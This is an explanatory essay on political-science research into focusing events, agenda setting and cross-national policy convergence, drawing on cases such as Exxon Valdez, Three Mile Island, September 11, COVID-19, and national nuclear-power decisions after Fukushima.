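# Focusing events and why countries respond differently to the same disaster

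## What a focusing event is and what it means for countries to converge

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused an accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Germany then decided to close its reactors, while France kept its own. Political scientists call this kind of disaster a focusing event, meaning a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Fukushima restarted arguments about nuclear power in Japan, Europe and the United States, and countries drew different conclusions from it, as the political scientist Thomas Birkland noted in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). Germany and France were reacting to the same accident, so the accident alone cannot explain why their responses differed.

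Two bodies of research are relevant to why countries respond differently to the same disaster. Research on agenda setting, which began with studies of the United States Congress, examines how problems come to officials' attention and what happens to them afterward. Research on policy convergence compares countries to see whether their policies grow more alike over time.

### Kingdon's broad sense and Birkland's narrow one

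The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He had interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy, and he wanted to know why some problems get onto the agenda (the problems officials are paying serious attention to at a given time) while others never do. Statistics alone seldom put a problem on the agenda. Kingdon wrote that problems need "a little push", which can come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

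Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive new machine that came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. He thought such symbols mostly reinforce what people already vaguely sense. An example of personal experience is a legislator who promotes research on a disease after a relative falls ill with it. Disasters draw attention more abruptly, and they draw more of it when the harm comes all at once. Flying is safer than driving, but an air crash kills many people at once, while road deaths are scattered. Every mention of air accidents in Kingdon's interviews came in 1979, the year a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and a few months after two aircraft collided over San Diego.

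Unlike a crash, a symbol has no date or place, and a policymaker's experience usually doesn't either, so it is hard to say what came before and after them. In *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland (1997) kept only the crisis or disaster and defined it more strictly. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come. The harm must affect, or be liable to affect, a definable area or "community of interest", such as airline passengers, who share a risk but live in different places. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time.

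The definition includes possible harm, so it covers near misses. One of Birkland's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. The clause about simultaneous knowledge is there for a political reason. Specialists and firms can often keep a slowly emerging problem among themselves, but they lose that advantage when everyone hears the news on the same day.

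*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, argues that the COVID-19 pandemic was not a focusing event, although many commentators called it one. Experts had long expected a pandemic, it struck no single place, and it built up over weeks and months. It still had a profound effect on what Congress and the press discussed, so something can dominate the agenda without being a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The boundary is not sharp, as DeLeo and colleagues conceded, since the swine influenza of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 spread fast enough to act much like sudden disasters. Other theorists use a broader category of shocks that includes recessions, shifts in public opinion and important court rulings. Birkland has instead narrowed the concept, proposing in his 2019 paper that scholars stop counting symbols and personal experiences as focusing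 events.

Birkland also speaks of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell on the day how much attention an event will draw or what officials will do about it. He calls his theory "retrodictive", meaning that it explains effects after they have appeared, and he has looked for them over the two years that follow an event. The word "potential" also helps avoid circular reasoning. If only disasters that changed the agenda counted as focusing events, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition. Researchers can instead check at once whether an event was sudden, rare and harmful, and later use evidence to determine its effect.

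An accident that meets every condition in the definition of a focusing event may focus attention in one country but hardly at all in another.

### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

Kingdon's wider theory, now known as the Multiple Streams Framework, describes policymaking as three concurrent and largely independent streams of activity. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to deal with. These conditions gain attention through indicators such as unemployment figures, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. In the policy stream, experts, officials and interest groups work on proposals. The strongest proposals, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), are carefully thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from organised interests,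 and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

A policy window is a short period in which a policy entrepreneur can join a problem, an available solution and a favourable political situation. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that promotes a prepared solution and uses an event to get it adopted.

Birkland uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Terrorism moved to the top of the problem stream in a morning. The policy stream already held proposals for tougher criminal law and wider intelligence gathering, many of which the American political right had wanted for years. The politics were as favourable as they could be. Supporters bundled these measures into the USA Patriot Act, and Congress passed it within seven weeks. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year later and reported in 2004, so the law preceded the official account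 of what had gone wrong. The Act was also not the most direct response to the hijackers' methods. They had carried weapons through lax airport screening and broken into unlocked cockpits, weaknesses that other legislation dealt with.

Policy entrepreneurs attach whatever proposals they have ready to an event, provided they can make the connection plausible. A disaster abroad enters the problem stream of many countries in the same week, but each country has its own available proposals and political situation. Two governments could therefore read identical reports of an accident and agree about its causes, yet adopt different measures. This is the first reason to expect one disaster to produce several policies.

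Kingdon devised the framework to explain how issues get onto the agenda, and later scholars had to extend it to the decisions that may follow. Its metaphors have also encouraged loose usage, a complaint that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis take seriously in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. They describe the window as a fleeting opportunity to join the streams, whereas Birkland's 2019 paper says that it represents the increase in attention from a formal political institution. A month of crowded hearings would therefore count as a window under Birkland's description, but under theirs only if a solution was also available and the politics were favorable.

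### Attention, beliefs and policy

The claim that a disaster "changed everything" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Attention is how much notice officials, the press and the public give to a problem. DeLeo and colleagues measured it by counting stories in the *New York Times* and entries in the *Congressional Record*, the running account of what members say on the floor of Congress. Beliefs are what people think about how dangerous the problem is, what causes it and what would help. Researchers usually measure them with surveys. Policy change is a new law, rule, programme or binding decision.

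Attention often rises without any lasting change in beliefs. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025), which introduces a set of studies on the subject, describes work by Richter and Safra on French opinion during the war in Ukraine. Emotional intensity at first helped to explain how important people in France thought defence was, but it stopped doing so as the war went on and more practical judgements became more important. The paper concludes that a crisis may produce a short spike of attention without a lasting shift in public support for the policy concerned.

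Attention can also rise without a change of policy. School shootings in the United States regularly dominate the agenda but do not often lead to policy change, in part because rival camps use the moment to promote their own accounts of the problem and crowd out everyone else's. By contrast, public outrage over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.

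Finally, policy can change while beliefs stay roughly the same. Many laws passed after disasters give existing programmes more money without much scrutiny of whether they work, so DeLeo and colleagues warn against treating a new law as proof that policymakers have learned something. Even the Oil Pollution Act can be read this way. Congress had been considering legislation on spills for years, and the spill may have done more to weaken opponents of the legislation than to change anybody's mind.

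### Convergence and divergence

Knill's *Introduction* (2005) to a journal issue on policy convergence defines the term as any increase in the similarity of a policy's characteristics across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. The definition does not specify a cause. Two countries may converge because one copied the other, because a treaty obliged both, or because each solved the same problem independently.

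To measure convergence, Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, look at the spread of countries around their average. Let x_i(t) be the position of country i at time t, m(t) the average of all n countries, and

σ(t) = √[ (1/n) · Σ (x_i(t) − m(t))² ]

the standard deviation, that is, the typical distance from the average. The countries have converged between an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂ if σ(t₂) is smaller than σ(t₁), and diverged if it is larger. With only two countries, σ is simply half the gap between them.

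Holzinger and Knill apply the measure to policy, but it can also be used for attention and beliefs. Attention converges when, say, the share of news coverage that countries give to a problem becomes more alike. Beliefs converge when their citizens or officials judge the danger more similarly, and policies converge when their laws, rules and binding decisions become more alike. In each case, divergence means that the gap between countries widens. Countries can converge on one and diverge on another, as the table shows with made-up figures for two invented countries, A and B.

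| | Country A, before → after | Country B, before → after | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | | | | |
| People who think reactors unsafe | 60% → 70% | 40% → 60% | 20 → 10 points | Beliefs converge |
| Years that reactors may still run | 40 → 10 | 40 → 40 | 0 → 30 years | Policies diverge |
| **Case 2** | | | | |
| People who think reactors unsafe | 50% → 70% | 50% → 45% | 0 → 25 points | Beliefs diverge |
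| Years between compulsory inspections | 10 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 6 → 0 years | Policies converge |

In the first case, an accident abroad alarms both populations and brings their opinions closer together. Country A's government faces an election and already has a closure plan, which it adopts. Most people in B are now worried too, but no party has taken up the cause and the law doesn't change. In the second case, the accident alarms people in A but slightly reassures people in B, who conclude that their own reactors are better built. Both governments then sign an agreement that requires an inspection every three years. Opinion converges while policy diverges in the first case, and the reverse happens in the second, so an observer can't reliably infer policy from opinion polls or opinion from the law.

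The measure also separates the gap between countries from the direction in which they move. Suppose that daily news stories about reactor safety rise from one to thirty in A and from one to five in B. Both countries are paying more attention than before, but they have diverged. Holzinger and Knill explicitly list this combination of a rising average and a widening spread for policy. When concern surges worldwide after a disaster, this divergence is easy to mistake for agreement. However, direction applies only to things that vary by degree, such as the strictness of a standard. Different kinds of policy instrument often can't be ranked as "higher" or "lower".

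Policies may converge more readily than beliefs. Knill reports an argument by the political scientist Peter Hall, who distinguished the ideas behind a policy from its instruments (a tax, a licence, a ban) and from the settings of those instruments (the rate of the tax). Hall argued that ideas are the hardest to change because they are tied to the dominant beliefs in each country, while a government can adjust a setting without changing its beliefs. If he is right, convergence of the kind in Case 2 should be easier to bring about than convergence of beliefs. Knill adds that other scholars dispute Hall's argument.

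Christopher Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, argued that much of the disagreement over whether governments in the developed world were becoming alike came from an inadequate concept of convergence. *Convergence*, an article on the same controversy, distinguishes convergence in debate, decisions, actual practice and results, and warns that the process can stop at any of these stages. Ministers in two countries may talk about an accident in the same words but decide differently, or pass the same rule but enforce it differently. Holzinger and Knill count only the policies that governments adopt because, they argue, too many other things affect the results. This makes comparison manageable, but it may miss large differences in what inspectors do under the same rule.

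Whether countries appear to converge also depends on which ones are compared. A few countries can move closer to each other but increase the spread of the whole group, if the position they move toward is far from everyone else's. The choice of dates matters too, especially for attention, which fades. The amount of coverage in two countries may differ widely a week after a disaster and be equally small two years later, while a law that one of them passed in the first month is still in force.

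## How a disaster becomes policy, and how often it does not

In Birkland's model, disasters lead to policy through a chain of steps. An event draws attention, interest groups mobilise, and people argue about the event's causes. Officials then choose among proposals, most of which existed before the event, and adopt a new policy. They may also learn something from the disaster. The chain can break at any step. If each of the five steps from the event to the new policy had an independent 80% chance of success, only about one event in three would lead to a new policy (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are made up, and in practice the steps affect one another, but a new policy can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

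Birkland argued in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) that awareness of a problem turns into policy only if the news media cover the event, a large part of the public cares about it, advocacy groups exist, and officials have policy ideas to draw on. Countries may therefore respond differently to the same disaster because they have different advocacy groups and different proposals ready.

### From the event to a new policy

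Deaths and damage costs only partly explain how much attention an event draws. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on *After Disaster* add the amount of media coverage, the scope of the disaster, how many people speak up about the issue, and their attitudes toward existing policy. Pictures also draw attention. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, broadcasters could show oil-covered wildlife in Alaska to the whole United States in real time, and Birkland wondered whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier. He also suggested that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent.

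After a disaster, people who had left the subject to specialists start paying attention, and interest groups respond to this larger audience. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often try to either expand or contain an issue after an event. Groups that want change gain from a wider debate, while those content with existing policy would rather keep the matter among experts.

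This step fails when nobody is organised to argue for prevention. According to the slides, witnesses who spoke to Congress about a particular earthquake mostly discussed disaster relief, while those who spoke about earthquakes in general mostly discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Witnesses on hurricanes mostly discussed relief in both cases. Apparently earthquakes, unlike hurricanes, had a constituency that kept talking about prevention between disasters. This gave the model more politics to describe, so it fits earthquakes better.

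People then argue about what caused the disaster. After two students killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, people blamed the easy availability of guns, violent films and video games, lax parenting, communities that had neglected their young people, and a lack of money for prevention programmes. Birkland and the political scientist Regina Lawrence found much the same range of explanations in the news as in the *Congressional Record*. The laws Congress eventually passed reflected only a few of these explanations, providing for harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security and violence prevention.

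Birkland attributes this narrowing to limits on what Congress could do. Local authorities run American schools, and the federal government mainly helps to fund them. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, rules out strict control of films and games. The National Rifle Association, the main lobby for gun owners, had enough influence in Congress to block effective gun control. Funding and criminal penalties were among the few tools left. The policy response therefore depends heavily on which institution makes it, and a parliament with power over schools or firearms could have heard the same explanations and passed quite different laws.

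Delay helps opponents of change. Birkland expects the number of proposed solutions to rise soon after an event, then fall as people work out which are affordable, lawful and politically possible. Supporters of change have to act while attention is high, but opponents can wait, and they have respectable reasons to ask for delay. After school shootings, the National Rifle Association has argued that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and unwise to legislate in the heat of the moment. The second argument is not always a pretext, since some laws passed in haste are bad, but delay also lets attention fade.

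A government can pass a law after a disaster without anyone having learned from it. Policy scholars distinguish between learning about policy instruments and learning about the problem itself. After an oil spill, for example, officials may learn that one kind of tanker rule works better than another. They may also ask whether the country should be drilling for oil in Alaska and shipping it south at all. Birkland believes that disasters can prompt either kind of learning but does not claim that they often do.

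### Exxon Valdez, Three Mile Island and September 11

Birkland concluded in *After Disaster* that different types of disaster produce different kinds of politics, and his best evidence is a contrast between two industries. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups were more likely than before to testify in Congress and to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the *Exxon Valdez*. This was sensible, because every mention of the ship reminded people of birds dying in a wilderness that Americans thought of as pristine. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

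After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, representatives of the nuclear industry were far more willing to discuss the accident before Congress. They presented it as a success for "defence in depth", the practice of giving a reactor several safety systems so that if one fails, another can work. The argument was plausible because the accident, unlike an oil spill, left no visible environmental damage to film.

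Birkland gives a second reason why the nuclear industry spoke up. American nuclear policy was already deeply polarised by the late 1970s, so the industry had no quiet arrangement left to protect. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting nuclear power, and a single joint committee of Congress had once dominated a closed policy subsystem (the officials, firms, experts and groups who regularly work on one policy area). Several congressional committees and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had since taken over. Two cases are too few to tell whether the industry spoke up because the accident looked harmless, because the industry was already in a public fight, or for both reasons.

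The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the old subsystem had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, and that civilian nuclear power in the United States was by then practically finished as a growing industry. This timing also undercuts the popular belief that the accident ended the construction of new reactors in the country. The accident may have sped up the decline, but comparing policy in 1978 with policy in 1982 would make its effect look much larger.

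After September 11, Congress adopted the Patriot Act long before the official inquiry, contrary to the order in the model. Even among aviation security specialists, the attacks broadened the discussion more than they focused it. The debate soon went beyond passenger screening and cockpit doors to bomb detectors, checks on airport employees and most of the other ideas that specialists had been discussing for years. These experts did not regard storming a cockpit as a new form of attack either.

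After September 11, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states and cities deal with disasters, into the new Department of Homeland Security. This reform had little connection with anything that had gone wrong that day. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), pointed out that the emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well given the scale of the attacks. Poor intelligence was a more obvious failure, but the FBI and the CIA stayed outside the department. FEMA was politically weaker than they were and less able to resist being moved.

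The new department concentrated on terrorism and gave less attention to natural hazards, and Birkland partly blames this for the confused response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If he is right, a reform that followed one disaster left the country less prepared for the next. His explanation is open to doubt because FEMA had begun to decline before September 2001. The Bush administration had by then abolished a programme that helped communities reduce damage from natural hazards. Birkland also accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s.

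### Why more attention can leave an event ambiguous

Birkland originally expected a disaster to clarify a problem. Policymakers would examine what had happened and learn which policies had failed, and the debate would narrow to a few explanations and remedies. In a 2019 conference draft, whose hypotheses he had not yet tested, he called this account mechanistic. He thought its main mistake was to treat increased attention and the search for information as a reduction in ambiguity. His early statistical work could not have revealed this mistake, because it measured how much people discussed an event and not what they said about it.

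More information may not settle an argument, and a disaster may not provide much of it. Earthquake engineers already know that earthquakes destroy weak buildings, so they learn only details from another one. Birkland adds that clarity can make policy harder to change. Rivals can often agree on a vaguely worded compromise, but if an event makes it obvious whose interests a reform would hurt, those people have more reason to fight it. He thinks American mass shootings may be an example.

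His revised view is that a large event turns into a symbol. It begins as something that happened at a known time and place, but as people keep invoking it, each side gives it the meaning that best serves its aims. The facts of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, for example, are compatible with three readings. The spill could stand for weak regulation of tankers, which would call for stricter rules; for a crew that was careless on one particular night, which would call for discipline or better training; or for a country that uses too much oil, which would call for a different energy policy.

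*Crisis Exploitation* (2009), by Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, describes the struggle over such meanings as a framing contest. A frame is an account of what went wrong, who is responsible and what should follow. Governments and their opponents promote frames that help them escape blame, gain political strength, and defend or advance the policies they already support. For example, a minister might call an accident a freak event to protect the current rules and their own job, while an opposition leader might attack both by calling it the predictable result of neglect.

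The contest over how to frame September 11 was brief and one-sided. American leaders and most of the media described the attacks as an assault on the nation and its values, and much less often as a failure of airport security. The first frame suited supporters of the Patriot Act. If the second had prevailed, the first major law might have dealt with cockpit security instead. After Three Mile Island, neither side's frame won outright. Opponents of nuclear power could point to the melted fuel as a warning of something worse, while the industry could point out that nobody had died.

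This makes policy harder to predict from the disaster itself. Investigators can largely settle how many people died and what caused the accident, but the winning frame depends on who is in government, who is organised and whom the public trusts. Those things differ between countries, so different frames can win after the same accident.

### What 85 governments reported

Case studies can't establish how often disasters change policy, because researchers tend to write about disasters that are already famous. Birkland concedes that he and his colleagues may have chosen their cases partly by outcome. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tried to avoid this bias by comparing 85 countries, whether or not their disasters were well remembered.

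The study's evidence on policy comes from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement on reducing the risk from natural hazards. Governments that took part scored their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 for a minor achievement to 5 for a comprehensive one. The activities fall into five areas, including early warning, education and preparedness. Governments reported in four rounds between 2007 and 2015, though many missed at least one.

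The evidence on disasters came from EM-DAT, an international database. It lists events that killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Nohrstedt and colleagues used 10,976 natural hazard events from 1970 to 2011. They needed such a long record because a flood that would be shocking in one country is an ordinary event in another. For each country they calculated

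H = (average harm in 2007–2011) / (long-term average harm)

ΔP = (average score in 2011–2015) − (average score in 2007–2011)

H compares a country's disasters from 2007 to 2011 with its long-term average, and a value above 1 means those years were worse than usual. Nohrstedt and colleagues calculated H separately for the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, using averages that went back ten, twenty, thirty and forty years. ΔP is the change in a country's average policy score, so a rise from 2.5 to 3.0 gives a ΔP of 0.5. If disasters lead to reform, ΔP should tend to be higher where H is higher.

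The researchers found that countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve their policies more than the others. If anything they improved slightly less, although the relationship was very weak. Across the various measures and baselines, the slope of the line linking H to ΔP averaged −0.08, and only six of the estimates were statistically significant. The result held when the researchers allowed for national income, type of hazard and countries' starting scores. Policy did improve in most places, with 74% of the countries reporting progress, 7% no change and 20% a decline (the percentages are rounded).

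The number of events made no difference either. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a policy window and that windows open as experience of similar events accumulates. If so, countries with more frequent disasters should have changed more. An opposing view is that frequent disasters keep governments busy with recovery, which uses up the money and staff that prevention would need. Nohrstedt and colleagues say that their results cast some doubt on accumulated learning, but they don't claim to have shown that relief work crowds out reform. They find institutional inertia more plausible, meaning that existing policies sustain habits and beliefs that outlast a shock.

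The null result is only as reliable as the scores, which officials gave to their own governments. Officials in different countries may have understood the scale differently, and nobody outside verified their reports. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that governments had little reason to cheat, because the scheme was voluntary and a good score brought no reward. They also compared the reports of Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Chile, the two countries with the largest improvements, with published research, but that checks only two of the 85 countries. Even honest scores could be misleading, because a severe disaster can reveal gaps that officials had overlooked, and a government might then lower its score in the same year that it improved its rules.

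Another problem is that both the disasters and the starting scores come from 2007 to 2011. If a flood in 2008 led to new rules in 2009, those rules would raise the country's starting score, and its improvement after the flood would look smaller than it was. A policy window should produce quick reforms like this, so the method may miss some of the cases that best fit the theory.

Most of the 10,976 events would also not count as focusing events. The database includes droughts and epidemics, which build up slowly, and its threshold of ten deaths admits many events that people elsewhere, sometimes even in the same country, hardly noticed. The study also had no unaffected countries for comparison, because Nohrstedt and colleagues excluded nine countries, including Sweden and Finland, for which the database recorded no hazard events from 2007 to 2011. They tested whether a worse run of disasters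 goes with more reform, not whether a single shocking disaster does.

Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered economic losses far above their thirty-year averages, about 5.5 times the average in Chile and 3.4 times in Japan. Japan's losses included those from the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Yet Chile's ΔP was 0.85, the second highest of all the countries, while Japan's was zero. The Japanese government's own account of how well it was managing natural hazards showed no change after one of the costliest disasters on record. The scores leave out the regulation of reactors, so they would not reflect any changes to it after 2011.

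Swaziland's policy improved the most, even though it had a milder period than usual, with about 60% as many people affected as average. Its reforms must have had some other cause. Cabo Verde also had a milder period than usual but reported a much smaller improvement. Comparisons like these suggest that something about the countries themselves affects how they respond, although the study was not designed to identify what.

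National scores may also miss reforms by cities, which often control building permits and land use. A country's score could stay flat while its flooded cities rebuilt their drains, so the null result for governments does not by itself rule out local learning. The same research group went on to study cities in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (2022). Uppsala University's *Data repository* holds the data for that study and for a later one on catastrophic floods, which comes closer to the rare, severe events that focusing-event theory is about.

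### Slow disasters

An epidemic can fit the model poorly even if it is far more destructive than an oil spill. COVID-19 built up slowly, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. China reported a cluster of respiratory infections on 31 December 2019. American health agencies were preparing their response in the first week of January, but widespread news coverage in the United States began only in February and March.

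To measure the pandemic's effect on the agenda, DeLeo and colleagues modelled how case numbers in several disease outbreaks since 1995 were related to the number of entries in the *Congressional Record* and stories in the *New York Times*. They report that each additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter (one standard deviation) was associated with almost 70% more entries and over 300% more stories. They seem to have read the model's coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, directly as percentages. If the coefficients are logarithms, as is usual for this type of model, they imply about twice as many entries and thirty times as many stories. The effect is very large either way, but the estimate is based on only nine months of the pandemic.

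Congress also acted quickly, passing eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a relief package worth $2 trillion. Nearly all of the laws paid for treatment and testing, supported households and businesses, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. The clearest sign of learning was a modest change to a new loan scheme, whose conditions Congress loosened after small businesses complained. None of the eleven laws was designed to prevent another pandemic. The study ended too early to capture later reforms, but its findings fit the pattern seen after hurricanes, when American politicians talk mostly about relief.

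DeLeo and colleagues propose sorting events by how fast the harm builds up and how long it lasts. A typical focusing event is fast and short, so it opens one policy window and is over by the time people argue about what to do. COVID-19 was fast and long. It opened several windows, one after another, but Congress had to respond while the emergency was still going on, which left less time to ask what had caused it. An event's duration may therefore affect what kind of policy follows, even when it has little effect on how many laws are passed.

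### Natural hazards and technological accidents

The study of 85 countries covered natural hazards such as earthquakes, storms, floods, droughts and epidemics. It included technological accidents only when one of these hazards caused them. Whether its null result also applies to a reactor accident or an oil spill depends on why natural disasters so often fail to change policy.

Some of the reasons disasters often fail to change policy apply to industrial accidents as well as natural hazards. Attention fades after both, and firms and regulators are at least as set in their habits as emergency planners. Nohrstedt and colleagues also found much the same result for every type of natural hazard they examined, so it probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to floods or earthquakes.

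Officials, however, find it harder to escape blame after a technological accident than after a natural disaster. Nobody causes an earthquake, and DeLeo and colleagues note that officials can escape responsibility if they persuade people that an event was unforeseeable. But a tanker has an owner, a reactor has an operator, and a government has usually licensed both. Opponents of the technology are often already organised, and the regulator can order new safety equipment or withdraw a licence. These differences give technological accidents a better chance of getting through the middle of Birkland's chain, where groups mobilise and argue about causes.

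Unlike earthquakes, technological accidents also give an industry a strong reason to resist new policy. An oil company or a reactor operator has a great deal to lose, and it has lawyers and experts to defend it. Technological accidents may therefore produce more varied results than natural disasters. Some lead to major laws, as *Exxon Valdez* would illustrate, while in other cases the existing system is successfully defended, and Three Mile Island would be an example. But both accidents are famous, and a fair test would also have to include forgotten spills and near misses.

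The study's null result probably applies to technological accidents in one respect, which is that the amount of harm is a poor guide to the policy that follows. Three Mile Island apparently killed no one but caused years of argument. The result is a much weaker basis for inferring that technological accidents make no difference on average, because the study contains no evidence about them.

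## What countries did about nuclear power after Fukushima

Fukushima lets researchers compare many countries' responses to the same technological accident. Governments learned of it at almost the same time, and about thirty countries had nuclear power plants, most of them with light-water reactors like those at Fukushima. Nuclear policy is also easy to compare because a country has few reactors, and each has a licence, an opening date and a closing date. Researchers can therefore avoid relying on governments' assessments of their own progress, which the study of 85 countries used. Müller and Thurner's *Phasing-out and Phasing-in Nuclear Energy in Europe* has separate chapters on Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy, and another on indicators for comparing nuclear policies.

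Other things were changing at the same time as the accident, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2017), a report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, tries to separate the accident's effect from the effects of electricity prices, the difficulty of financing reactors, and competition from gas, coal and renewables. A government that cancelled a reactor in 2012 may have done so out of fear after the accident or because gas was cheaper.

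The accident began on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat, and pumps had to keep cooling it. The tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators that powered the pumps. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) cites an estimate that the plant released about a third as much radioactive caesium as Chernobyl had in 1986. According to Swissinfo, a Swiss public news service, the disaster displaced more than 150,000 people.

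### Ten countries before and after

The table gives each country's policy just before the accident, its main decision within two years, and its position in late 2026. The score in brackets is a rough summary, with +1 for plans to build reactors or bring them back, −1 for plans to end nuclear power or stay without it, and 0 for anything in between.

| Country | Just before March 2011 | Within two years | Late 2026 |
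|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Planned to raise the nuclear share of electricity from 30% to 50% by 2030 (+1) | Announced an exit in the 2030s, without full cabinet approval (−1) | 15 of 33 reactors restarted; replacements planned (+1) |
| Germany | Had just postponed an agreed exit (0) | Shut 8 of 17 reactors at once; law to close the rest by 2022 (−1) | No reactors since April 2023; restart ruled out (−1) |
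| Switzerland | Power companies sought permits for new reactors (+1) | Decided not to replace its reactors (−1) | Parliament voted to lift the ban on new reactors; public vote due in February 2027 (0) |
| Italy | No reactors; government planned a return (+1) | Referendum rejected the return (−1) | Law prepares a return; no reactor authorised (+1) |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 required all seven reactors to close (−1) | Kept the exit policy (−1) | Exit law repealed; two reactors running (+1) |
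| Taiwan | Three plants running and a fourth under construction; eventual exit intended (0) | Repeated that intention but continued construction (0) | No reactors since May 2025; working towards a restart (0) |
| France | About 75% nuclear; building a reactor (+1) | Reviewed safety and kept its reactors (+1) | Six new reactors planned, perhaps eight more (+1) |
| United Kingdom | Planned new reactors (+1) | Reviewed safety and kept the plans (+1) | Expanding (+1) |
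| United States | Government supported new reactors (+1) | Regulator ordered safety upgrades and licensed new reactors (+1) | Technology firms pay for new and reopened reactors (+1) |
| China | Expanding fast (+1) | Paused approvals, then resumed them in 2012 (+1) | Still expanding (+1) |

A country's reliance on nuclear power does little to explain how it responded to Fukushima. Japan imported more than 80% of its energy, and nuclear power was almost its only domestic source. Britain produced most of its own energy, yet it was the only one of the three countries Skea and colleagues compared that was unambiguously committed to new reactors after the accident. Switzerland decided to give up nuclear power even though it got more than 40% of its electricity from it, according to TagesWoche's *Letting go of atomic energy won't be easy*. The director of a Swiss energy institute pointed out at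 the time that the country, unlike Germany, had no idle power stations it could restart.

Governments differed on whether to keep their reactors, but they responded much more alike on safety. The OECD NEA study describes technical assessments of every operating nuclear plant and a general rise in safety requirements worldwide. Within weeks of the accident, the European Union announced "stress tests" of all 143 reactors in its member countries, according to Global Issues' *Fukushima Forces Europe To Rethink Nuclear Energy* (2011).

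### What counts as a change

The number of countries that changed policy after Fukushima depends on what counts as a change. Four definitions produce four very different counts for the same ten countries over the same two years.

| Definition of change | Countries that meet it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Any official response, including a safety review | All ten | 10 |
| A decision against nuclear power, compared with policy just before the accident | Japan, Germany, Switzerland, Italy | 4 |
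| A legally binding decision of that kind | Germany, Italy | 2 |
| A binding decision that also went beyond the country's earlier exit policy | None, judged by where policy was heading | 0 |

Germany shows why the starting date matters when judging how much policy changed after Fukushima. In 2000 the government agreed to phase out nuclear power, with the last reactor due to close in about 2022. In autumn 2010, when the country's 17 reactors had a combined 67 operating years left, Angela Merkel's government postponed the exit by adding 196 more, an average of nearly twelve per reactor. The accident happened about five months later. On 30 June 2011 parliament voted, with 513 of 600 votes in favour, to close the last reactor by 2022.

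This sharply reversed Germany's policy of February 2011, but left the final closing date almost the same as under its 2009 policy. Germany also went further than the 2009 policy by shutting eight reactors immediately, so the zero in the last row of the table slightly understates the change.

Uekoetter (2012), in *Fukushima and the Lessons of History*, treats Germany's decision to give up nuclear power as the last step in a "long farewell". Germany built its reactors between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. By the 1980s its power companies had realised that they had overestimated future demand, and they showed little interest in building more. Uekoetter still thinks Merkel would not have changed course without Fukushima. If he is right, the accident brought the exit forward by roughly a decade but was not the original reason for it. American nuclear power was in a similar position before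 Three Mile Island.

Italy is an even clearer case of a return to earlier policy. It had closed its four reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and in 2011 voters rejected a government plan to return to nuclear power. A researcher would record a major change when counting political decisions but no change when counting reactors, because Italy had none operating before or after Fukushima.

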